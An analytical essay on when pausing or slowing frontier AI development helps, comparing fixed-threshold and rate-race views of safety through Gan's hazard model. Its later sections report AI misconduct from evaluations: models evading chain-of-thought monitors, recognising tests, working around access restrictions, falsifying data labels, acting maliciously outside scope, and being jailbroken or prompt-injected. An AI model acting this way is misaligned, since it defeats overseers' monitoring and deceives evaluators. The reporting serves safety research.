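# Pausing, slowing and spending a lead in AI development: how the answer depends on whether safety is a fixed bar or a continuing race

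## What the two views say about safety and capability

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Frontier capability means which tasks those systems can complete, how reliably, and with how little human help. As it has risen, people have proposed stopping, slowing or redirecting development until safety work catches up. What such a proposal can achieve depends on what "catching up" means. Some people treat safety as a problem that researchers will one day solve, after which the danger is past, so they can recommend a pause with a definite end. Others think safety work has to grow for as long as the systems do, so they have to ask what happens in the years after a pause.

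The main input to this work is compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a regulator might pace AI development, divides a company's compute among three competing uses: serving customers, research that makes the next system more capable, and safety research. Safety research covers alignment (making systems pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside them), and testing. AI systems also do some AI research. Much of that research is software engineering, so a system that writes good software speeds up work on its successor. It can also speed up safety research, though not necessarily by as much.

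Safety research produces safety knowledge, the accumulated methods for aligning, understanding and testing AI systems. A pause is a period in which frontier capability stops advancing. Safety research may continue during a pause or stop too, and the arithmetic below shows how much difference that makes.

### A fixed bar and a rising one

Write C for frontier capability and S for safety knowledge. On the threshold view there is a level of capability, C\*, at which AI becomes dangerous, and a fixed level of safety knowledge, S\*, that is enough to deal with the danger. If capability reaches C\* at date T, the whole requirement is

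S(T) ≥ S\*.

Nothing before T matters except through its effect on S(T). If the condition holds at T, further progress adds little risk.

On the rate-race view no single S\* exists. Each level of capability has its own required level of safety knowledge, R(C), and R rises with C. The requirement is

S(t) ≥ R(C(t)) at every date t, for as long as capability grows.

If S and R are equal today, safety stays sufficient only if S grows at least as fast as R. R's growth rate is the additional safety knowledge required per unit of capability, multiplied by the units of capability added each year. A pause temporarily sets the second factor to zero but does not change the first.

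The positions labelled here as the "threshold view" and the "rate-race view" go by various names, and few of the people who hold them would use these terms for themselves. Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *Safety tax functions* (2024) comes closest to comparing them directly. It starts from two ways of talking that seem hard to reconcile, "finding a solution to the alignment problem" and "paying a safety tax", and plots both on one graph, with capability on the horizontal axis and the safety level needed on the vertical. For what Cotton-Barratt calls a once-and-done problem, the curve flattens after somebody finds the solution. Fire-resistant materials, for example, still work in much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. For an ongoing problem, the curve keeps climbing. In computer security, for example, every advance in the underlying infrastructure opens new routes of attack.

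Both S\* and R(C) assume an acceptable level of risk without stating it. Cotton-Barratt makes this explicit by replacing the single curve with a set of contours, one for each level of risk that people might tolerate. For a well-understood problem, the contours are close together, so a little more safety work turns a poor position into a good one. They are far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is, as may be the case for AI. Cotton-Barratt also acknowledges that treating capability and safety as single quantities is a simplification, because different parts of each may matter at different times.

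McAleese (2022) takes a position close to the threshold view in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, which examines when superintelligent AI should arrive to minimize the total risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. McAleese suggests counting the alignment problem as solved once the risk from the arrival of superintelligence falls to about 1 in 1,000. If that risk starts at 50 percent and falls by about one percentage point per year of research, both of which are guesses, a solution would take roughly 50 years. The danger would then be over, because an aligned superintelligence would not itself be a threat and could remove the other threats. McAleese calls the figures very uncertain, and they are also old, since the paper gives GPT-3 as an example of a recent system. The position resembles the threshold view because it treats safety as the result of a finite amount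 of work. It differs from the pure form because risk falls a little with every year of research, so arriving slightly short of the target is only slightly worse than reaching it.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took a position much nearer the rate-race view in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He argued that if everyone shared his estimate of the risks, the world would pause until it was clear how to go some distance further with negligible catastrophic risk, then advance no further than that before pausing again. He thought it plausible that the right amount of time to spend paused, or alternating between small advances and pauses, was decades or more. He does not claim that the safety requirement rises for ever, but on his account each further advance needs a new case that the risk is negligible.

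### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up, and the units of safety knowledge are arbitrary.

Take the threshold view. S is 40 today, S\* is 100, safety research adds 10 units a year, and dangerous capability is 4 years away. On arrival S is 40 + 4 × 10 = 80, which leaves a shortfall of 20. A pause of 2 years during which safety research continues at its usual pace adds the missing 20 units and closes the gap exactly. Capability then reaches C\* in year 6 with S at 100, and the job is done. In general the length of pause needed is

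(S\* − S on arrival) ÷ (safety gained per year of pause).

If the pause also halves the pace of safety research, perhaps because researchers lose access to new systems or to money, the same gap takes 4 years to close. If safety research stops altogether, no pause is long enough, and capability reaches the danger point later with S still at 80.

In the rate race, suppose S and R are both 40 today. Capability advances raise R by 15 a year, and safety research raises S by 10. Without a pause, safety falls behind by 5 units each year. If capability work pauses now for 2 years while safety research continues, R stays at 40 and S gains 20, so capability work resumes with a surplus of 20 units. The surplus then shrinks by 5 a year and is gone after 4 years.

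| Years from now | S | R, no pause | Margin, no pause | R, two-year pause now | Margin, two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | −10 | 40 | +20 |
| 4 | 80 | 100 | −20 | 70 | +10 |
| 6 | 100 | 130 | −30 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 120 | 160 | −40 | 130 | −10 |

The pause replaces six years of growing shortfall with six years of adequate safety, and even in year 8 the margin is better than it would have been. But the margin still falls at the same rate as before. A pause can therefore solve the problem if safety is a fixed bar, but if safety has to keep pace with capability, a pause only postpones the problem unless the rates change.

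The surplus lasts longer if safety research speeds up or capability growth slows after the pause. If researchers use the two years to find better methods, and S then grows by 12 a year instead of 10, the surplus of 20 shrinks by 3 a year and lasts nearly 7 years. If S grows by 15 a year, the surplus never shrinks. The same is true if capability grows at two thirds of its old pace, because R then rises by 10 a year, which safety research can match indefinitely at its original rate.

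Karnofsky's alternation of pauses and advances also averages out to development at two thirds speed. In the example, each two-year pause allows four years of development, so a developer who repeats the cycle is paused a third of the time and never falls below the requirement. Over each six-year cycle, capability growth raises R by 60, and S also rises by 60.

The two views give the same figures until work resumes after a pause, so an observer could easily mistake one case for the other. In year 4, with no pause so far, S is 80 and the level needed is 100. A 2-year pause then brings S to 100. Once work resumes, the threshold problem is over, but in the rate race S falls behind the level needed again, by 5 units a year.

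### State hazard and step hazard

The example covers safety knowledge but not how risk builds up while people wait or advance. To address that, much of the literature uses a distinction from chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and a step risk from passing into a new one. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* says that cumulative state risk grows with the time spent in the state. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk does not in general depend on how long the transition takes. Bostrom illustrates this with a minefield, which is no safer to cross by running.

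Writers differ over which state they mean. Bostrom, and McAleese after him, mainly mean the world before superintelligence, which is exposed to asteroids and wars that an aligned superintelligence could prevent. The step is the arrival of superintelligence. Waiting then prolongs the exposure, but the added risk may be small. McAleese estimates the total natural extinction risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percent a year, and compares this with the full percentage point by which a year of alignment research might lower the risk from AI. Human-made risks such as engineered pandemics are larger and make the comparison much closer. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, he also judged the state risks of the pre-AI world to be low relative to the step risk from AI.

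Gan applies both terms to AI itself, and this is the more useful sense for decisions about pausing. State hazard is then the risk that accrues for each month of operating systems of a given capability. A system in use can act against its developers' intentions, and longer use gives it more chances. Step hazard accrues for each gain in capability, however long the gain takes, because a newly trained system has properties that nobody yet knows. With C and S as before, Gan writes the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet, as

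[h(C) + k(C) × pace of capability] × e^(−S).

Here h(C) is the state hazard of a system with capability C, k(C) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and the last factor is the protection that safety knowledge gives. Gan's S has a definite unit, unlike the S in the invented example. Adding about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to Gan's S halves both the state hazard and the step hazard.

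A second made-up example shows how speed affects risk. State hazard is 0.01 a month, and the step hazard of a certain advance is 0.10 in total, with safety knowledge held fixed. If the advance takes a year, cumulative hazard is 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22, which corresponds to a 20 percent chance of catastrophe (1 − e^(−0.22)). If it takes two years, cumulative hazard is 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.34, or a 29 percent chance. Going slower raises the risk because it adds a year of exposure without reducing the step hazard. Only safety research done in the extra year could reverse this, by shrinking both terms. A pause also carries risk on either view, because it removes step hazard while it lasts but the state hazard from systems already in operation continues.

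The threshold view is compatible with state hazard, and the rate race with step hazard, although the names suggest the opposite pairing. The two views differ on how much safety knowledge a given capability requires, while the two hazards differ in whether danger accrues with time (state) or with progress (step). Karnofsky's position is close to a rate race, but much of his worry is about steps. He worries that even a modest increase in scale might produce a system with catastrophic potential, and that the next increase might do so again. A threshold problem can also consist entirely of state hazard. Suppose a dangerous system is already in use, and one method would make it and all its successors safe. The bar is fixed, but every month until researchers complete that method carries risk.

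A decision-maker therefore needs to know both which view is right and what the mix of hazards is. The view determines whether the benefit of a pause lasts, while the mix determines how much risk there is during it. In Gan's scenario, that risk depends heavily on which system is running. Before any protection from safety knowledge, the state hazard rises from 0.00235 a month at the start of the period he models to 2.82 a month at the end. These figures are illustrations rather than measurements, because they follow from assumed inputs, including an even split between state and step hazard.

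### Requirements that rise and then level off

Few real problems fit either extreme. Even Cotton-Barratt's examples of clean solutions have lasting drawbacks. Error-correcting codes, for instance, solve the problem of noisy signals but make every transmission slightly less efficient. In computer security, new vulnerabilities never stop appearing, but many individual ones can be fixed completely.

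The mixed case that matters most for a pause is a requirement that climbs for some time and then flattens. In this version of the invented rate race, S and R both start at 40, but R rises by 15 a year for only six years of capability progress and then stays at 130. Without a pause, safety is 30 units short when R stops rising. A 3-year pause at the start, with safety research continuing, builds a surplus of 30, which lasts exactly until R stops rising. S then pulls ahead, so the pause has solved the problem permanently, as it would on the threshold view, even though the case looked like a rate race while R was rising. A 2-year pause on the same path builds a surplus that runs out six years after the pause begins, and safety is then inadequate for three years until S reaches 130. The length of a pause can therefore decide whether it solves the problem or only delays it. The right length depends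 on where R flattens, which nobody can tell from its rise so far.

Gan's formula gives one way to see what would make a requirement level off. Suppose a regulator caps the monthly hazard at some ceiling c, and leave step hazard aside. Keeping under the cap then requires

R(C) = ln(h(C) ÷ c),

or zero where the hazard is already below the cap. If the unprotected hazard h doubles with every unit of capability, R goes up by the same 0.69 each time, without end, and that is a rate race. If h grows in a straight line, R still has no upper limit but climbs more and more slowly. If h itself approaches a limit, so does R, and the problem has a threshold after all, somewhere ahead.

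Gan's own scenario is an abrupt mixed case. It covers the takeoff period, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The regulator faces a requirement that rises steeply during this period and stops rising at the end because the model ends there. The final system's unprotected state hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so R reaches about 4.05, or 5.8 halvings. The baseline counts no danger after the period ends, on the assumption that the last system, still under human control, can help align its successors.

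A smoother version appears in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which studies how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for AI-driven growth. The paper ties the hazard to consumption, its measure of how far growth has gone, and in one variant the hazard rises towards a limit m̄ instead of growing without bound. If capability took the place of consumption, the required level of safety knowledge would approach ln(m̄ ÷ c). Whether a hazard that levels off is acceptable depends on how high the limit is and how averse to risk the decision-makers are. In the paper, a planner whose risk-aversion parameter is above one accepts only a very low m̄, however much faster AI makes the economy grow. At or below one, the planner tolerates far more risk, and how much depends on the size of the gains.

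Cotton-Barratt expects a different profile for AI, in which the safety tax (the ratio of total spending on safety to total spending on capability) peaks, probably when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, and then falls to a lower long-run level. Cotton-Barratt argues that weak systems need little protection, that at technological maturity there is nothing left to discover about capability or safety, and that the years in between have to pay for safety research as well as its application. Required spending on safety can keep rising even as the ratio falls. If the long-run tax is 5 percent and spending on capability doubles, required spending on safety doubles too. This is still a rate race, but safety can keep up with a steady, affordable share of the budget, and the hard part would be getting over the peak.

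## Working out which view fits the situation

Under both views, the figures are the same until work resumes after a pause, so a decision-maker needs other evidence to tell which one applies. Three questions help. Does safety knowledge gained from present systems still protect people when systems become stronger? Does the required level of safety keep rising, or does it level off once a trusted system can align its successors? And can anyone measure how far safety is from that level, or only whether it is getting closer?

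### Does safety knowledge carry over to stronger systems?

The term for this carry-over is transfer. The invented examples above assumed that it was complete, so S never fell. Gan also gives a version in which it can. Capability C runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and

monthly change in S = new knowledge per month − d × (pace of capability) × S.

The constant d measures transfer loss. If capability rises by ΔC, the fraction of earlier knowledge that remains useful is

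e^(−d × ΔC).

When d is 0, as in Gan's baseline, all knowledge carries over. When d is 0.69, half of it survives the capability gain of the whole takeoff period, and about 71 percent survives a gain half that size. Knowledge fades only as capability grows, so none of it fades during a pause.

Gan's S is a logarithm, so if the final system had only half of the 4.05 it needs, its hazard would fall by a factor of about 7.5 instead of 57. To hold S at 4.05 while capability rises by one unit, researchers would have to replace about 2.8 units of lost knowledge. A company that keeps using its usual 5 percent of compute for safety research produces about 1.55 units over the scenario's 18-month takeoff period.

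Gan does not connect the equation with the threshold and rate-race views, so the connection is an interpretation. If d is near zero and the required level is flat, a sufficient stock of knowledge stays sufficient, as in the threshold view. If d is large, the stock shrinks whenever capability advances, so researchers must keep rebuilding it to meet even a flat requirement, at a rate that depends on the pace of progress, as in the rate-race view. Full transfer favours the threshold view but does not prove it, because the required level may still be rising. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points with full transfer, but by only 44 with half. Transfer loss can also favour starting the pause later.

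*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the better evidence that methods carry over. AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten known failures in small models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). The team then applied the best method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Each larger model was trained afresh, so the result shows that the training method carries over. The experiment did not test whether the improved behaviour survives extensive further training on other tasks, and a model five times larger is still far from one that outclasses human experts.

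OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model, reports that training against an automated attacker, which hides malicious instructions in documents and web pages, kept working from one model generation to the next. With Astra, the share of such attacks that failed rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. On 1,810 attacks collected by an outside firm, Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds fell from 27.0 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5 percent for Astra. But OpenAI also scaled up the method between the two models, so the results combine what the old knowledge still contributed, which is all that d concerns, with what the new effort added.

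Other results are less encouraging. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examined alignment training done between a model's initial training and its final tuning. This extra stage helped in favourable conditions, but it generalised inconsistently to behaviours that the researchers could not demonstrate explicitly, and small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override its effects. The experiments covered three model families and one fairly simple main setting, mostly with a single run per condition.

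Safety does not always improve from one model generation to the next. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran the same automated search for harmful prompts against successive versions of Google's Gemma. The attacks succeeded 19.0 percent of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7 percent on Gemma 3 and 12.3 percent on Gemma 4. The weak points also changed. Success on cybercrime prompts was 47 to 83 percent in the earlier generations but 2 percent in Gemma 4, while success on misinformation prompts rose from 17 percent in Gemma 2 to 80 percent in Gemma 3, then fell to 53 percent in Gemma 4. Mitra ran the search three times per model and does not claim statistical significance. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) followed eight releases and found that attack success rose 8 percent for newer GPT models and 10 percent for newer Claude models, but fell 7 percent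 for Pixtral and 5 percent for Qwen.

Neither comparison measures d. Developers change a model's data, size and safety training all at once, so a worse score may reflect faded knowledge or less effort. To estimate d, somebody would have to apply the same method, unchanged, to successively stronger models. If the method cut the failure rate by a factor of 8 on one model and 4 on the next, S in Gan's units would fall from 2.08 to 1.39, so two thirds would survive. If the same loss recurred at each step, the method would cut failures by a factor of only 1.5 on the fourth model after the first. Real losses may be less regular, and a method could hold for several generations and then fail suddenly.

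### The decline of chain-of-thought monitoring

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they act, and a second system can read this chain of thought for signs of misconduct. This is one of the more useful safety methods available, though it has recently become less so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that monitors are less able to detect its misbehaviour. It also describes Astra as the better aligned of the two.

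According to OpenAI, Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model has more control over what appears there. In one evaluation, Astra shortened its reasoning when told that a monitor was present, sometimes enough to escape a monitor that reads only the chain of thought. Astra can also complete far more tasks without written reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

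The suspected cause matters for choosing between the two views. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct training pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that architecture changes do not explain the increase in control. The increase does correlate with growth in what the model can do without written reasoning. If that correlation is causal, the method lost value because capability rose, which is the kind of loss that d represents, but one comparison within one company's models cannot establish that it is causal.

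The finding is also limited because it rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. Monitors given only the model's actions would still catch many highly destructive acts. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed inside innocent-looking text, although a critic's LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the claims that the model cannot do this unjustified. OpenAI expects to soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour if later models show similar declines.

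The loss may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a training procedure that encourages a model to include information relevant to its output in its chain of thought. The procedure uses no feedback from a monitor, so it does not give the model a particular monitor to evade. It substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately degraded, and on three benchmarks it improved the prediction of safety-related behaviour in models they had not degraded. Nobody has reported similar results for Astra. Even if the procedure works on Astra, it is new safety research that a gain in capability made necessary, so it fits a rate race in which safety is keeping up.

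Transfer also depends on what developers choose to build. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. The experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until humans could no longer read any of the reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. So d depends partly on policy, and an agreement on architectures could lower it.

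### Can research on today's models protect against much stronger ones?

Much of the disagreement about transfer concerns how far ahead people are looking. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argues that early systems at the level of human experts will probably differ from present ones in degree more than in kind, so existing alignment techniques could be adequate if developers have many independent ways of catching failures. The essay predicts that this approach will stop working for systems that reason substantially better than people, because existing methods would probably align them less well and they might get around tests in ways no human tester could have anticipated.

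A sceptic can object that even moderate uncertainty about whether a method transfers to new systems compounds over generations. If a method has a one-in-four chance of failing at each new generation, the chance that it still works after four generations is about 32 percent. Researchers would have to check it on each new system, which they can't do during a pause because there are no new systems. A method that works for reasons that don't depend on the particular system would avoid this problem, but Anthropic doubts that theory will advance far enough in the short term to predict reliably whether an attempt at alignment will succeed. A pause looks more useful to people who think such general methods are within reach.

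### Does the required level keep rising?

So far, the safety bar has risen, at least in one developer's judgment. Astra is the first model to reach what OpenAI calls the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, at which a system can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by encrypting saved versions of the model, monitoring all of its tool use and requiring alignment tests before staff could use it. Some of these controls followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so they reflect a lesson from that incident as well as a higher requirement.

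The main argument that the required level, R, will flatten is that a trusted system could take over the work of aligning its successors. Gan's baseline rests on the same argument. Strictly, such a system makes S grow faster without changing R, so the problem behaves like a threshold problem only if S then keeps up with R without further human effort.

In an early test of the first step, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit, against 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. But the capability gap was small, 156 against 158 on an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. The early version had also already received some alignment-relevant training, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.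 The test shows that a system can do useful alignment work on a slightly stronger one, but it is far from showing that a chain of such steps would work.

Chen and colleagues also give a reason to expect a race even when AI does the research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about 30 minutes. More serious failures may appear only when a system has worked on its own for days, so experiments on them would take far longer. Capability research gets quicker feedback, so alignment might keep improving but more slowly than capability. Some failures are also too minor in weak models for anyone to have built a test for them, which leaves an automated researcher with nothing to optimise against. These experiments don't settle whether trusted AI can end the danger altogether, but they give no reason to assume a plateau in advance.

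### Can anyone measure the distance to the bar?

Planning a pause with a definite end requires estimating how much safety knowledge is still missing. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces later hazard. The height of the safety bar is also uncertain. Gan's scenario uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, but Gan also cites a forecast of 25 percent and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If a regulator keeps the scenario's ceiling on monthly hazard and scales the danger to each figure, the final system's state hazard must be halved about 5.8 times at 75 percent, 3.6 times at 25 percent, 2.1 times at 10 percent and 1.1 times at 5 percent. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different periods and outcomes, but people who accept the same ceiling could still disagree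 fivefold about how many halvings are needed.

The direction of change is easier to measure. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models and found 34 serious flags for misaligned behaviour with Astra and 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test built after Astra's training had ended, Astra tried to work around a warning or access restriction in 19 percent of runs, against 64 percent for Sol. If hazard fell in proportion to the serious flags, it would have slightly more than halved, but there is no evidence that it does. OpenAI also cautions that a model that doesn't fail in its tests won't necessarily respect every restriction elsewhere.

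Measured rates also depend heavily on the test. AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to be open by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The same model's rates differed by a factor of 30, and neither is its rate in real use.

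The larger difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, every such measurement would make its behaviour look better than it is. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI removed the cases with visible awareness, serious flags fell, if anything, slightly more, by about 57 percent instead of 53.

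Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. The model stated awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that the low rates are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the model was so often aware of being tested and the testing period was so short.

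Removing the cases where awareness is visible does not fully solve the problem, because a model may register a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open-weight models, which anyone can download. For every model, a classifier distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This internal difference does not prove that a model behaves differently because of it.

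If evaluation awareness grew predictably with model size, evaluators could perhaps correct for it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported predictable growth across 15 models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but left out the Qwen family because its results were anomalous. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen among 11 models, found that awareness within a family sometimes rose and fell with size or declined, and concluded that the data do not support a simple universal law. Evaluators therefore cannot safely extrapolate a correction from small models to the next large one.

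Even the direction of change is open to dispute. The LessWrong critic argues that some of Astra's apparently better-aligned behaviour may be a warning sign. OpenAI also identified misaligned behaviour in its replayed tasks by judging the model's chain of thought, so a fall in monitorability weakens the evidence that alignment improved.

### Acting while the answer is uncertain

More testing is less useful for deciding between the two views if capability advances in small steps. Suppose a decision-maker considers the two views equally likely and watches whether a frozen safety method still works on the next model. If the chance of success is 80 percent on the threshold view and 30 percent in a rate race, one success raises the probability of the threshold view to 73 percent, and a second raises it to 88 percent. But after a small step, most methods will probably still work on either view.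 If the chances are 80 and 70 percent, two successes raise the probability to only 57 percent. A failure would be more informative, and so would a success across a large gain in capability, but testing across a large gain is more dangerous.

Wrongly assuming a threshold is worse than wrongly assuming a rate race. The first mistake leads a developer to stop checking just as safety starts to fall behind, while the second leads it to keep funding tests and safety research it no longer needs. If an undetected shortfall would be 50 times as bad as the burden of another year of checking, that year of checking is worthwhile whenever the chance that it prevents such a shortfall is above 2 percent. This argument supports continued checking and keeping the ability to slow down again, but it does not justify an indefinite pause, because waiting has its own risks, including the state hazard of systems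 already in use.

Anthropic's essay describes a procedure that developers can follow before they know which view fits. A developer audits a model with several independent methods, looks for the cause of any warning sign, retrains from an earlier point and keeps monitoring after release. Each round also selects, slightly, for models that pass the tests without being safe. A handful of rounds could be too many with only two or three tests, but a large and varied set might stay useful for thousands. It makes sense to keep some tests out of this process entirely, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmark.

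Before work resumes, a decision-maker can decide what evidence would change the plan. If a frozen method works less well on a new system, or monitorability falls again, it is sensible to assume a rate race, and any further advance should wait until safety research has made up the loss. A plan that treats the danger as over needs much stronger evidence: methods that keep working across several large gains in capability, safeguards that have stopped growing, and test results that do not depend on the model failing to recognise that it is being tested.

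## Calculating what a pause is worth

A decision-maker who doesn't know where the safety bar lies can still estimate what a pause would achieve. In the invented threshold problem, safety knowledge S will be 80 when dangerous capability arrives, and safety research adds 10 units a year. Suppose the required level S\*, previously set at 100, is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 140. Without a pause, S clears the bar only if S\* is below 80, which has a 25 percent chance. A 2-year pause during which safety research continues brings S to 100 and raises the chance to 50 percent. Each further year adds 12.5 percentage points until S reaches 140 at six years, after which more delay doesn't improve the odds.

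Uncertainty about S\* makes short pauses more useful. If S\* were known to be 100, a pause would have no benefit until the 24th month, when the full benefit would arrive at once. When S\* could be anywhere in the range, every month adds about one point.

Waiting also carries risk. Suppose the systems already in use carry a hazard of a catastrophe of 2 percent a month during the pause, and safety research does not reduce it. A 2-year pause then has a 62 percent chance of ending without a catastrophe and a 50 percent chance of clearing the bar, so the overall chance of success is 31 percent, up from 25 percent with no pause. A 6-year pause is certain to clear the bar, but its overall chance of success is 24 percent, slightly worse than not pausing. The best length is about 26 months.

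In the rate race, one month of pause buys two more months before safety falls behind again. The general figure is

(yearly growth in S) ÷ (yearly growth in R − yearly growth in S),

which is 10 ÷ (15 − 10) = 2 in the invented example. If R rose by 11 a year, each month of pause would buy ten. If it rose by 30, each would buy half a month. There is no point past which delay stops working, because the tenth year of a pause buys as much time as the first. But the result is in months of adequate safety, while the threshold example gives a chance of success. Comparing them requires a common measure of danger.

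### The value of one month

Gan measures both costs and benefits in hazard. During a pause only state hazard accrues, and three quantities determine whether another month is worthwhile:

- m is the safety knowledge that researchers gain in a month of pause.
- A is the hazard still ahead, meaning the sum of all the monthly hazards from now to the end of the takeoff period if nobody pauses.
- w is the hazard of standing still for a month, which is the current system's state hazard after the protection from safety knowledge, h(C) × e^(−S).

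A month of pause adds m to S, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−m). For small m, that is a cut of about m, so the month saves roughly m × A. It costs w in extra exposure. The value of the month is therefore

v = mA − w.

This derivation assumes that all the new knowledge transfers to stronger systems, and that the company then continues on its original path at its original pace. In practice, compute keeps growing during a pause, so a company could move faster when it resumes.

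A longer pause is worth less than v times its length, because each month leaves less hazard for the next one to remove. A pause of n months counts as

(1 − e^(−mn)) ÷ m

effective months, and the total saving is v times that number. The number grows with n, so if the first month of a pause is worth taking, every later month is worth taking too. The invented threshold example had a best length of 26 months because its waiting hazard stayed at 2 percent. In Gan's model, safety research during the pause also makes the existing system safer, so the cost of waiting shrinks along with the benefit.

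A decision-maker who takes the rate-race view has to choose a horizon before using the formula. Gan stops counting hazard when the takeoff period ends, which keeps A finite. If danger instead continued forever, and safety research only just held it at 5 percent a month, A would have no upper limit, so v would be positive however little the researchers learned, even though a catastrophe would be certain eventually. If a 12-month pause added as much knowledge as it does in Gan's scenario, and that knowledge lasted, the monthly hazard would fall to 1.8 percent. The pause would then delay catastrophe, as in the invented race, raising the average wait from 20 months to 56.

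The formula also has no fixed bar. Each unit of S removes the same proportion of the remaining hazard, so no single month of research eliminates it. On a pure threshold view, months of research would barely reduce the hazard until one month crossed the threshold and removed almost all of it.

### From 75 percent to 40

Gan's worked example is a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff period. At full speed the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, so the hazard still ahead is A = ln 4, or about 1.386. Researchers gain m = 0.0861 a month, and the first system's hazard is w = 0.00235 a month. The value of a month is

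v = 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117.

The 12 months count as 7.48 effective months, so the pause lowers cumulative hazard by 7.48 × 0.117, or about 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511. A cumulative hazard of 0.511 corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe (1 − e^(−0.511)).

Almost all of the remaining hazard comes after the pause. The new knowledge multiplies later hazard by 0.356, which leaves 0.493, while the year of waiting adds only 0.018. Waiting adds so little because most of the hazard comes late. At full speed, capability passes the halfway point in month 15.1, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the remaining three months. For the same reason, the value of a pause depends on when it starts, and a pause that starts late in the period has negative value.

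By the same formula, each of the 12 months lowers the risk by a similar amount, between 2.5 and 3.1 percentage points. A second year, if rivals allowed one, would lower the risk to about 18 percent.

### Why the 40 percent is not a finding

The fall to 40 percent is an input to the model. Nobody has measured m, so Gan worked backwards from a judgment by the AI Futures Project. As Gan reports it, the group expects the 75 percent risk to fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with compute standing still and safety research keeping its usual share. He then solves for the value of m that makes such a pause end at 40 percent, so the formula is bound to return 40 percent when it uses that value.

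So the figure depends on a judgment about one policy and on an assumption that a different policy would have the same effect. If the group had said 60 percent, the same fit would give m = 0.037, and a month of research would remove 3.6 percent of later hazard instead of 8.3 percent. If it had said 20 percent, a month would remove 14.5 percent.

The other inputs are also judgments or assumptions:

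| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project judgment |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75 percent | AI Futures Project judgment |
| Chance of catastrophe under the capped regime | about 40 percent | AI Futures Project judgment |
| Time a rival would need to catch up | about a year | AI Futures Project judgment |
| Capped regime works like a 12-month pause | – | Gan's assumption |
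| Split between state and step hazard | half each | Gan's assumption |
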